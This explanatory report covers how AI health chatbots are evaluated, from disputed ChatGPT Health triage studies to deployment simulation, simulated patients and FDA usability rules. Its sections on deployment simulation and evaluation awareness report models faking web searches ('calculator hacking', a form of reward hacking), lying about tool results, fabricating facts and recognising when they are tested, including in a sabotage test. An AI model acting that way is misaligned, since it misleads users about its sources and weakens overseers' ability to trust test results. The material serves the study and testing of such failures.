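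In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera replied that the exam format, not the models' ability, was causing the failures. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so they tested five leading models on 17 scenarios of their own. The models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time when they could answer patient-style messages freely. The difference was largest in the asthma case, where GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Two Gemini models recommended it in six and zero runs in the exam format and in all 25 free answers, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

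However, these were new scenarios, and the diabetic patient was much more obviously ill than in the original study. The free-answer tests also changed several things at once. In October the group, now including Sheng, published a second experiment with the original 60 texts, without the 16 variations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave them to six models in four formats:

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 texts | Emergencies rated below D |
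|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style wording, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This partly reversed the March result. Forcing the models to choose a letter now made them look safer, and the researchers withdrew their general claim that natural conversation restores performance. The emergency figures still come from four texts, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the changes.

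Most of the free answers that counted as failures were more careful than the letter C indicates. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The scale has no letter for "today", and the graders were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often recorded a C. Whether this advice is safe depends on what the patient does next. A patient with a meter at home may be in hospital within the hour, but one who reads only "be seen today" may wait until the evening.

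The reference standard is also open to question. The doctor who checked a sample of the answers did not agree that the asthma patient necessarily needed emergency care. The doctor's preferred level of care fell within the original study's accepted range for only six of 15 contested answers. Some of the measured error may therefore be disagreement between doctors, although this is one doctor's opinion on a deliberately difficult sample.

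The format does not explain everything. When the asthma text included measurements, the six models chose D in all 12 runs with the original prompt. ChatGPT Health chose C for the same prompt and in 13 of the 16 variations. According to the study's records, it ran on a smaller model at the time, GPT-5 mini, which may be part of the reason. The second experiment also cannot show whether forcing a model to answer with a letter makes it recommend more urgent care or only changes the scoring.

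The 51.6% is therefore a result for two illnesses in one answer format, and it should not be used to estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But the reply did not test ChatGPT Health, so it does not show that the product is safe. A better test would let the chatbot ask its questions, give it scripted answers, and then score its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment in the field. It would suit the NHS triage tool, which relies on follow-up questions.

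The original study also found a fault that a test of the model's advice alone would have missed, though it received less attention in this dispute. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a link to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts who had considered a method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the text contained only symptoms and history, and in none when it also contained normal test results. Both versions asked the model to answer with a letter, so the answer format alone cannot explain the difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested texts about more patients with suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only four of 14.

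OpenAI has since changed the models behind ChatGPT. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that doctors had found fewer missed warning signs in answers from the newer GPT-5.5 Instant than in answers from older models or other doctors. Automated monitoring of real health conversations also showed a 71% fall over two months in answers with a possible factual problem. These results are encouraging, but a relative fall does not show how many problems remain. Neither result comes from repeating the disputed test, so they do not show whether the asthma patient would now get the right advice.

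### Safety tests in system cards

Developers publish results from scenario tests and red teaming in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For ordinary use, they typically test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as its predecessor on these tests, with one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. Such a comparison shows whether a model has got worse, but a buyer still has to decide whether the predecessor was good enough for the intended use.

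Such tests can reveal problems in time to fix them. In June, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely dealt with this by changing the instructions the model receives on claude.ai, its own chat service. A hospital that builds a chatbot on the same model writes its own instructions, so it should not assume it has the fix.

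OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is not an estimate of how many real attempts would succeed, because the requests were designed to get past the model's refusals and OpenAI has further safeguards outside the model. The results are useful mainly for comparing the two models, and only on the kinds of attempt tested. OpenAI also found that Astra responded more safely to difficult requests from real use and from human red teamers, while refusing fewer harmless ones.

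Stricter safeguards can also hinder ordinary users. When Claude Fable 5 detects certain risky topics, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and that some of the affected requests were harmless. At a million sessions a day, that could mean nearly 50,000 affected sessions. The figure includes justified interventions, so it is not a false-alarm rate, but a product builder would still need to know how many of its own users' sessions are affected.

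OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These tests check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The company added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should also consider the remaining failures and the evidence that the model sometimes recognises a test.

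## Replaying past conversations and simulating users

A developer whose chatbot is already in use can test its next model on real messages from past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The method, called deployment simulation, avoids the tidy wording and obvious format of test cases written for an evaluation. A new product has no past conversations to use, so its developer usually has a second model play the user instead.

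### The five steps of deployment simulation

1. Sample: the team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. Reply: the candidate model writes the next reply.
3. Audit: an automated search goes through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Estimate: the team fixes a grading instruction for each known kind of misbehaviour, and another model applies it to every reply. The share of replies it marks is the forecast.
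5. Check: after release, the team applies the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compares the rates.

Suppose a patient asked the old chatbot "still got that headache, can i take 2 more". The new model receives the conversation up to and including that message, with the old model's replies, and writes its own answer. The patient never sees this answer, so nobody is harmed if it is bad.

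Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all dangerous replies, it will do so both times, and the forecast will still look accurate.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, held from August 2025 to March 2026, with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

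### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the replay with two simpler methods. One uses "challenging prompts", real messages that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

The replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replay predicted the direction in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. For GPT-5.1, for example, the challenging prompts predicted more help with violent wrongdoing, while the replay predicted less. The real rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. However, a developer does not know before release which changes will be large. Over all 27 comparisons, small changes included, the replay was right in 20 and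 the challenging prompts in 16.

Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, which suits rates that range from about one to several hundred per 100,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. These figures are less impressive than they sound. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast that repeated the old rates would probably correlate well too.

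In fact, the replay did not beat the assumption of no change overall (p = 0.66). It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the actual counts, and on this measure one large success and one large failure almost cancelled out:

| Category (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
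| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |

The replay's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A reviewer could therefore start from the old rate and read the replies where the replay predicts a large change.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts are the April ones, so the team finished them after the release but before seeing the results. OpenAI's summary calls them pre-registered and does not mention the update. The March forecasts did not beat the assumption of no change either (p = 0.64), and their lead over the challenging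 prompts could have been luck (p = 0.13).

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, and both had favoured the replay. With the errors corrected, the replay's lead over the challenging prompts has a p-value of 0.047, which they say readers should not treat as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool to do a sum but acts as though it has searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well in training without doing what the developers wanted. The sum may be right, but the user gets a false idea of where the answer came from. Similar behaviour would be worse in a triage chatbot if patients believed it had looked up current medical guidance.

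The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later replayed that release, their automated audit detected it, so they conclude that the audit would have found it in time. This is encouraging because nobody had written a test for it. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew it existed.

The replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate for GPT-5.4 was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction and about three times the GPT-5.2 rate. A team that relied on the replay would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

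To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay itself. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the software, because the replay generated replies through a different system from the one that serves users. They say they have since fixed this. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

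A team can run the same check before a release by replaying the deployed model on its own past conversations. If the replay's estimate for a category is far off for that model, its forecast for the next model deserves little weight.

### What a replay leaves out

The study covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, which users may prefer for sensitive subjects, as well as business accounts, conversations with attached files and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, such as a hospital's own chatbot. The forecasts would also not cover the photos that patients send to the NHS triage tool.

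The method can also miss rare harms. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service with ten million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 50 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Red teaming is still necessary for such rare failures.

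The replay also stops after one reply. In a long conversation with a lonely man who hints at suicide, the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the replay may not show whether the new model would have encouraged him to depend on it from the start. Early experiments with longer replays did not noticeably improve the estimates, though a new feature could still change what people ask for.

Tool use is harder to replay than conversation. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) may delete a file or send an email, and letting an untested model do so on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, giving the simulating model access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses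 and read-only versions of online services.

A judge model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, and a different judge might have distinguished the two more often. OpenAI used the method again on its internal coding traffic for the GPT-6 Astra system card in September 2026.

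Outsiders without access to a developer's private conversations can replay public ones, such as WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

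In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. But prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. Public chats are therefore good enough for a rough comparison of chatbots, but a health service would do better to replay its own records, if patients have agreed.

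### Evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, the result says little about how it will treat users. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
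| The model's written reasoning says that it is being evaluated | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The written reasoning considers how others oversee or grade the model | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The ranges in the last column cover six groups of tests. The first row shows that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. In the second row, the rate was zero on the coding and mathematics tests, and the 26.8% comes from a group of tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims). Within that group, more than half of the sample came from one test of whether the model would sabotage safety work, where the rate was 43.7%, while several other tests had a rate of zero.

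Most tests seem to be recognizable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations lack these features because real users wrote them, so it makes sense that the replay's rates are close to those of real use. However, the second and third measures only detect what the model writes down.

Models' recognition that they are being tested is becoming a bigger problem. According to the AI news publication Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning, so the count may understate the problem. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra early, judged its own tests less informative because of these mentions. Replaying past conversations can only partly make up for this, because the scheming that such tests are meant to detect may be extremely rare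 in ordinary use, and a sample of ordinary conversations is unlikely to contain it.

### When a model plays the user

To simulate a user, the team gives one model a description of a person and a problem, and tells it to ask the chatbot for help. The two models exchange messages until the simulated user has what it needs or gives up, and a grader scores the result. The chatbot can ask follow-up questions, which the disputed tests of ChatGPT Health did not allow. The team can also make the simulated user difficult, as in the mental-health tests that OpenAI lists in the Astra system card.

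Simulating users also lets testers control what the user leaves out. Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, simulated patients with 33 kinds of headache and facial pain. The patients differed in traits such as talkativeness and command of English. A simulated doctor asked each patient between 20% and 100% of a fixed list of questions, and the models under test then read the transcripts.

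With complete transcripts, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis among its suggestions 97.5% of the time. With only 20% of the information, it should often have answered that it could not decide whether the patient needed a scan or other test, but it did so in 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2% with full information. The smaller GPT-5-mini recommended self-care or a routine appointment in up to 54.8% of emergencies. The researchers made all 33 diagnoses equally common and the models could not ask questions, so these figures do not estimate real failure rates. They do show that the models were overconfident when information was missing, which is a specific fault a team could work on.

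*VeriSim* (2026) supports the same conclusion. When simulated patients communicated less clearly, the listed models' scores fell by about 15 to 25 percentage points. Human evaluators rated the conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), 96.6% of the medical facts that simulated patients mentioned matched their assigned profiles. The realism and accuracy results are reassuring, but a simulated patient can sound convincing and match its profile without making the mistakes that real people make.

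Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, checked this directly. In an experiment with 1,298 people, participants used one of three chatbots to work out what was wrong in a written medical scenario and what care they needed. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participant. They told it that it had no medical knowledge, should use everyday language and must not invent symptoms. They ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each chatbot, for 300 conversations in total.

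The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. For real people using the same chatbots, the figures were no higher than 44.2% and 34.5%. The simulated patients also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. A team testing with simulated patients could therefore see all ten succeed in a scenario that many real patients would get wrong.

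The simulation was also poor at showing which scenarios were hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher on the level of care, real people scored only two to three points higher, with wide margins of error. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions showed no relationship. The comparison covered only ten scenarios and used GPT-4o, now an old model, but the likely cause is not specific to that model. The simulated patient has the whole case description and passes on what matters, while real participants often left out important details.

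Newer models still do not imitate users accurately. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The service agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulators gave more information at once and were unusually polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Generally more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

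Simulated users can make an agent's score too high or too low, so a team cannot correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made an agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The agent's success rate also changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users matched real users least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A health service's simulation may therefore be least reliable for patients whom the chatbot is already more likely to misunderstand.

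### Making simulated users more realistic

Telling the model to behave more like a person has not worked well. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features became more human, but the overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In *AutoSim* (2026), which deals with conversational search, a simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Better prompts, including examples of real messages, changed such averages, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Retraining the model closed the gap between simulated and real sessions and removed a bias in the test results.

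In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to simulate users. They first trained it on the user's side of WildChat conversations, after which it sounded natural but tended to stray from its task. They then rewarded it for conveying the whole task and for fooling a detector of simulated users. When they kept the detector fixed, the model soon learned to fool it with a few very long messages, so they retrained the detector every 25 steps.

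The researchers count a conversation as valid if the simulated user covers at least 80% of its task, ends the conversation properly, avoids basic faults such as copying out its instructions, and passes as human on at least one of three detectors. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt. Of the real conversations, 80.2% were valid. When the user had seven separate things to convey, as a patient with a complicated history might, UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6%. A team that discarded the invalid conversations would be left mostly with simple cases.

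*TRACER* (2026) produced more realistic-looking simulated dialogues. Human judges who saw a real and a simulated dialogue side by side picked the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. When general-purpose models simulated the user, judges picked the real dialogue over 98% of the time. But a simulated user that seems real to readers can still lead to the wrong test result.

A more useful check is whether simulated users react to a worse product as people do. *ConvApparel* (2026) took simulators that had learned from conversations with a good shopping assistant and paired them with a deliberately poor one. They showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as real users did, although a detector could still tell them from people. A simulator like this could help a team choose between two versions of a chatbot even if its absolute scores were wrong.

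Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For the triage tool, that smaller set should include patients who write little, leave things out or speak limited English, because simulators are most likely to get these patients wrong.

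## Usability tests with representative users

In a usability test, people who resemble the intended users carry out realistic tasks with the system while a researcher watches for problems. If someone leaves out a symptom or misreads a question, the researcher can ask why.

### How a test works

The team first decides whom to recruit. In its 2016 human factors guidance, the FDA recommends separate groups for people who do different tasks or who differ in ways likely to affect how they use the device. For the triage tool, patients would be one group and the clinicians who read its summaries another. Each group should include a realistic range of ages, reading levels and disabilities. Diabetes can damage eyesight, for example, so a test of a diabetes device should include people who see poorly. The maker's employees should not take part in the final test because they could bias it.

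Participants receive the same training as real users, which for a health chatbot usually means none. If there is training, the test starts at least an hour later, and sometimes days later, because people forget what they learned.

The participants then work through all the critical tasks in a natural order, including rare ones where an error could cause serious harm. The team has already written down what counts as success. With a chatbot, the wording of the task can spoil the test, because participants may copy a phrase like "you have chest pain radiating to your left arm" from the task card. A better card describes a tight feeling across the chest and an ache down one arm, and the researcher takes it away before the participant starts typing.

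The researcher gives no hints during the tasks. Participants can read the instructions if real users would have them, but nobody tells them to. The researcher records use errors, repeated attempts, signs of confusion and "close calls", in which a user makes an error but corrects it before it can do harm. For example, a patient has a close call if they answer "no" to a question about chest discomfort, hesitate, and go back to change the answer.

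The researcher asks open, neutral questions to check whether participants have understood the advice. "What would you do now?" is better than "Would you call an ambulance?", which suggests the answer.

Finally, the researcher interviews each participant about every error. Some people make several errors without noticing and have no complaints, while others make none but point out a confusing screen. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line still attached to the patient. They say the on-screen options confused them, and two participants who did not make the error mention the same problem. The maker redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and the error disappears.

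Some errors do not lead to a redesign. In another example, several people read the warning but still skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, because "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept this risk, since changing the device further would probably not help and the benefits of the meter outweigh the risk of infection.

The test itself can also cause errors. Participants may not check an expiry date because they don't expect a researcher to hand them expired parts. The FDA accepts such explanations, but if a report contains many of them, the test was probably unrealistic. Users can also make better decisions in a chatbot test than they would in real life. Someone acting out a heart attack in a quiet office is in no pain and can easily agree to call an ambulance, while a real patient might prefer to wait.

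### What the team measures

The main measures are task success and use errors, which the researcher observes directly. Time is less useful, and the FDA wants it measured in a final test only for tasks where speed matters medically, such as using a defibrillator. For the triage tool, the team should time how long a patient with chest pain takes to reach the emergency advice, but not how long someone takes to describe a sore knee.

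Many teams also use the System Usability Scale (SUS), a questionnaire that the engineer John Brooke developed in the 1980s. Participants rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are negative. The score is calculated as follows:

1. For each odd-numbered statement, subtract 1 from the rating.
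2. For each even-numbered statement, subtract the rating from 5.
3. Add the ten results and multiply the sum by 2.5.

Someone who rates every positive statement 4 and every negative statement 2 gets 3 points per statement, or 30 in total, which gives a score of 75. Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. The average across several hundred studies is about 68, so 75 is fairly good.

The SUS is quick and works well for comparing two versions of a product. It does not show what is wrong with a product or whether the product is safe. A patient whom the triage tool sent to the wrong place might still give the tool a score of 90.

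### Formative and validation tests

The FDA's recommendations for formative tests and for the final validation test differ in several ways:

| | Formative test | Validation test |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Sketch, mock-up or prototype | Final design, including instructions |
| Tasks | Those that the team is unsure about | All critical tasks |
| Participants | Flexible; staff may take part | At least 15 from each user group; almost never staff |
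| Thinking aloud | Useful | Not acceptable, because people don't normally do it |
| Interruptions | The researcher may stop to discuss a problem | None until the tasks are over |
| Result | Changes to the design | Evidence that users can work the system safely |

Formative tests are usually small. According to Outsourced Pharma (2019), the technical report IEC 62366-2 suggests that five to eight participants can reveal many of the problems.

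If a maker skips the formative tests and then finds design flaws in the validation test, the FDA treats that test as formative, so the maker has to fix the flaws and test again. The agency does not accept a promise to fix a harmful flaw in the next version. It accepts better instructions or more training as a remedy only if the maker provides data showing that they work.

### The sample-size formula

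Suppose each user has a probability *p* of running into a certain problem. The chance that one user misses it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent users all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the test reveals the problem is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In the early 1990s, the usability researchers Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer found that the probability *p* of a single test user encountering a given usability problem averaged 0.31 across several studies. At that rate, five users would be expected to encounter 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%, of the problems. The popular rule that five users are enough comes from this calculation.

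The rule works much worse for rarer problems. If *p* is 0.05, five users reveal the problem only 23% of the time and fifteen users 54% of the time. The team would need 59 users for a 95% chance of seeing it. In a service with 200,000 patients, an error that one in twenty makes would affect 10,000 people, and a test with fifteen users could easily miss it.

Using an average *p* also makes a test look more thorough than it is. Suppose half of a product's problems have a *p* of 0.57 and the other half a *p* of 0.05. The average is 0.31, but five users would reveal 99% of the first half and 23% of the second, or about 61% overall instead of the 84% calculated from the average.

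The average *p* can also be much lower for real products. Law and Hvannberg, in *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests* (2004), analysed tests of a website for sharing teaching materials. Seventeen people in four countries each tried ten tasks, and together they encountered 88 problems, not counting translation faults. The average *p* was 0.14, and 41 of the problems affected only one person. When so many problems turn up only once, a test has probably missed others, so the researchers also calculated an adjusted *p* of 0.09 to correct for this. With that value, the formula implies that the test found about 80% of the problems and missed about 22 others.

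A small test can lead a team to overestimate the share of problems it has found. The three English speakers encountered 21 problems, and each ran into 40% of those on average. A team that had tested only these three would have calculated a *p* of 0.40 and concluded that it had found 78% of the problems, when it had found 24% of the 88.

The results also depend on who analyses the sessions. In the English sessions, the less experienced of the two evaluators found 13 problems and the other found 20, so a second evaluator may help a team as much as a few more participants would.

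### Why the FDA recommends fifteen users

Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people on one piece of software and then drew random sets of different sizes from the 60. Some sets of five had found 99% of the known problems and others only 55%. The FDA guidance reproduces her results for 100 sets of each size:

| Users in the set | Problems found by the worst set | Average |
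|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

The average for five users is close to the 84% that the formula predicts. But a team usually runs only one test and cannot tell whether it has a good set of users or a bad one. A larger sample helps mainly by making a very bad result less likely.

The FDA used these figures to support its minimum of 15 participants per user group, which became customary for medical devices. It calls 15 a practical minimum and says a statistically correct number would be extremely difficult to calculate, because nobody knows *p* before the test. It adds that some types of device may need more participants.

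Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2014), in *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?*, criticised the recommendation while it was still a draft. They argued that no fixed number can guarantee a reliable test, and that even 50 people may be far too few for some devices. They also pointed out that other researchers could not check Faulkner's data, and that any official minimum encourages makers to stop when they reach it. They proposed that the team re-estimate *p* as it adds participants and continue until it has probably found a target share of the problems. They suggest 80% for many consumer products, about 97% for medical devices and 100% for some safety-critical tasks.

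Borsci and colleagues are right that 15 participants are not enough for every product. Faulkner's percentages come from a single program and count only problems that at least one of her 60 users encountered. But the alternative relies on an estimate of *p*, and an early estimate can be misleading, as it was with the three English speakers. No finite test can establish that it has found every problem. It is probably best to start with 15 participants and recruit more if the last few are still revealing new problems.

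The FDA would reply that a validation test is meant to find the causes of errors, not to measure how often they occur. A single serious error can justify changing the design. This is a sensible use of a small sample, but a test with no errors is only weak evidence that errors are rare. If none of 15 patients makes a certain error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, using the same 95% bound as for automated tests.

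### What changes when the system uses AI

Unlike an infusion pump, which responds the same way to every participant who presses the same button, a chatbot may give two patients different answers even if they type the same words. A participant may therefore never see the answer that would have caused trouble. Suppose the chatbot words its emergency advice unclearly in one conversation out of ten, and half of the patients who read the unclear version misunderstand it. The probability *p* that a given participant reveals the problem is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and a test with fifteen patients would miss it almost half the time.

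To deal with this, the team can save an unclear answer from its scenario tests and show it to every participant. Then *p* is 0.5, so fifteen patients are almost certain to reveal the problem. But a saved answer cannot respond to what a participant types, so the team also needs sessions with the live system. It should record these conversations and the model version, or it may be unable to work out what caused an error.

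Users of AI also have to interpret advice and sometimes reject it. In its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, the FDA explains that this is difficult because people may not be able to check the reasoning of a large neural network, even with full information about it, while they can follow a simple decision tree. The agency expects more errors when users have little training in interpreting the output, when they must act urgently, and when updates change the model. All three conditions apply to a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain.

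Explanations can help users judge an AI system's advice, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The FDA warns that poorly designed explanations and visualisations could "significantly mislead users" and wants makers to test them.

A usability test can check whether people trust the system too much or too little, but only if some of its advice is wrong. Suppose each clinician reads ten of the triage tool's summaries alongside the patient's own words, and two of the summaries leave out a warning sign. A clinician who accepts all ten is right 80% of the time but misses both errors. One who rejects all ten catches both errors but gains nothing from the eight good summaries. The team should report separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. It should also keep the share of wrong summaries low, because participants who notice many errors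 will check more carefully than they would at work.

Distrust can be dangerous too. In one of the FDA's examples from 2016, a user ignores a genuine warning that a device is overheating because it has given many false alarms. Similarly, a patient whom the triage tool has twice sent to hospital unnecessarily may ignore its advice the third time.

Large studies such as those by Bean and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues show how often people fail with AI assistants, but the reasons are harder to find. Interviewing users after each failure would help a team choose a remedy. For example, a patient may have left out a symptom because it seemed irrelevant, in which case the chatbot needs to ask about it directly, or may have mentioned it and got no response, which is a fault in the chatbot.

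### The FDA's guidance of May 2026

On 29 May 2026, the FDA issued its final guidance on which human factors information makers should include when they apply to market a device. The guidance took effect on 1 August. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) describes the FDA's three categories of submission. In category 1, the maker gives only a conclusion and a short summary. Category 2 adds a description of the users, the setting, the interface and known problems, along with the reasons for not submitting a validation test. Category 3 adds the use-related risk analysis and a full report of the validation test.

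Makers find their category by answering up to four questions, which the FDA calls decision points:

- **A.** Is this a change to an authorised device, or a new device that can rely on evidence from a similar one by the same maker? If yes, go to B. If no, go to C.
- **B.** Does anything change in the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling? If no, the submission is in category 1. If yes, go to C.
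- **C.** Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? If no, the submission is in category 2. If yes, go to D.
- **D.** Should the FDA see validation data, given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of the existing safeguards? If no, the submission is in category 2. If yes, it is in category 3.

Point D is new. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explains that under the 2022 draft, a "yes" at point C led straight to category 3. One of the FDA's examples is a new single-use lancet for pricking the skin. It has critical tasks, but people have used similar simple lancets for years, so it now falls into category 2. Replacing the monochrome screen on an infusion pump's programmer with a colour touchscreen belongs in category 3, because the interface is complex and users of such pumps have a history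 of errors.

The new question saves makers some paperwork but leaves room for disagreement. Lenz asks whether a long record of safe use could keep a complex interface out of category 3, and advises makers to have their test results ready in case the FDA asks. The categories determine only what a maker submits. Fiala and Maiorana confirmed that the categories do not lower the standard of testing, which remains in the older human factors guidance. The August revision of that guidance kept its basic expectations.

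A new symptom chatbot that counts as a medical device would probably fall into category 3, since it has critical tasks and its type of interface has little history of safe use. Updates are harder to classify. The FDA's example of category 1 is a better algorithm for detecting lesions in the gut, with no change to the interface. A new model in a chatbot may change the interface, because the FDA counts the information a device gives its users as part of the interface, and the model may word its advice differently or ask different questions. The maker should therefore answer "yes" at point B unless it can show that the replies have not changed in ways that matter to users.

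### The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices

The 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices refers makers to the general human factors guidance if their device has a critical task. If a device has no critical task but its maker relies on information to control a risk, any usability evaluation used to support that control should show that users can both find the information and apply it. For example, if a symptom diary for adults carries a notice that it is not for children, the test would need to check whether a father sees the notice and then stops entering his daughter's symptoms, rather than just ask him afterwards if the notice was clear.

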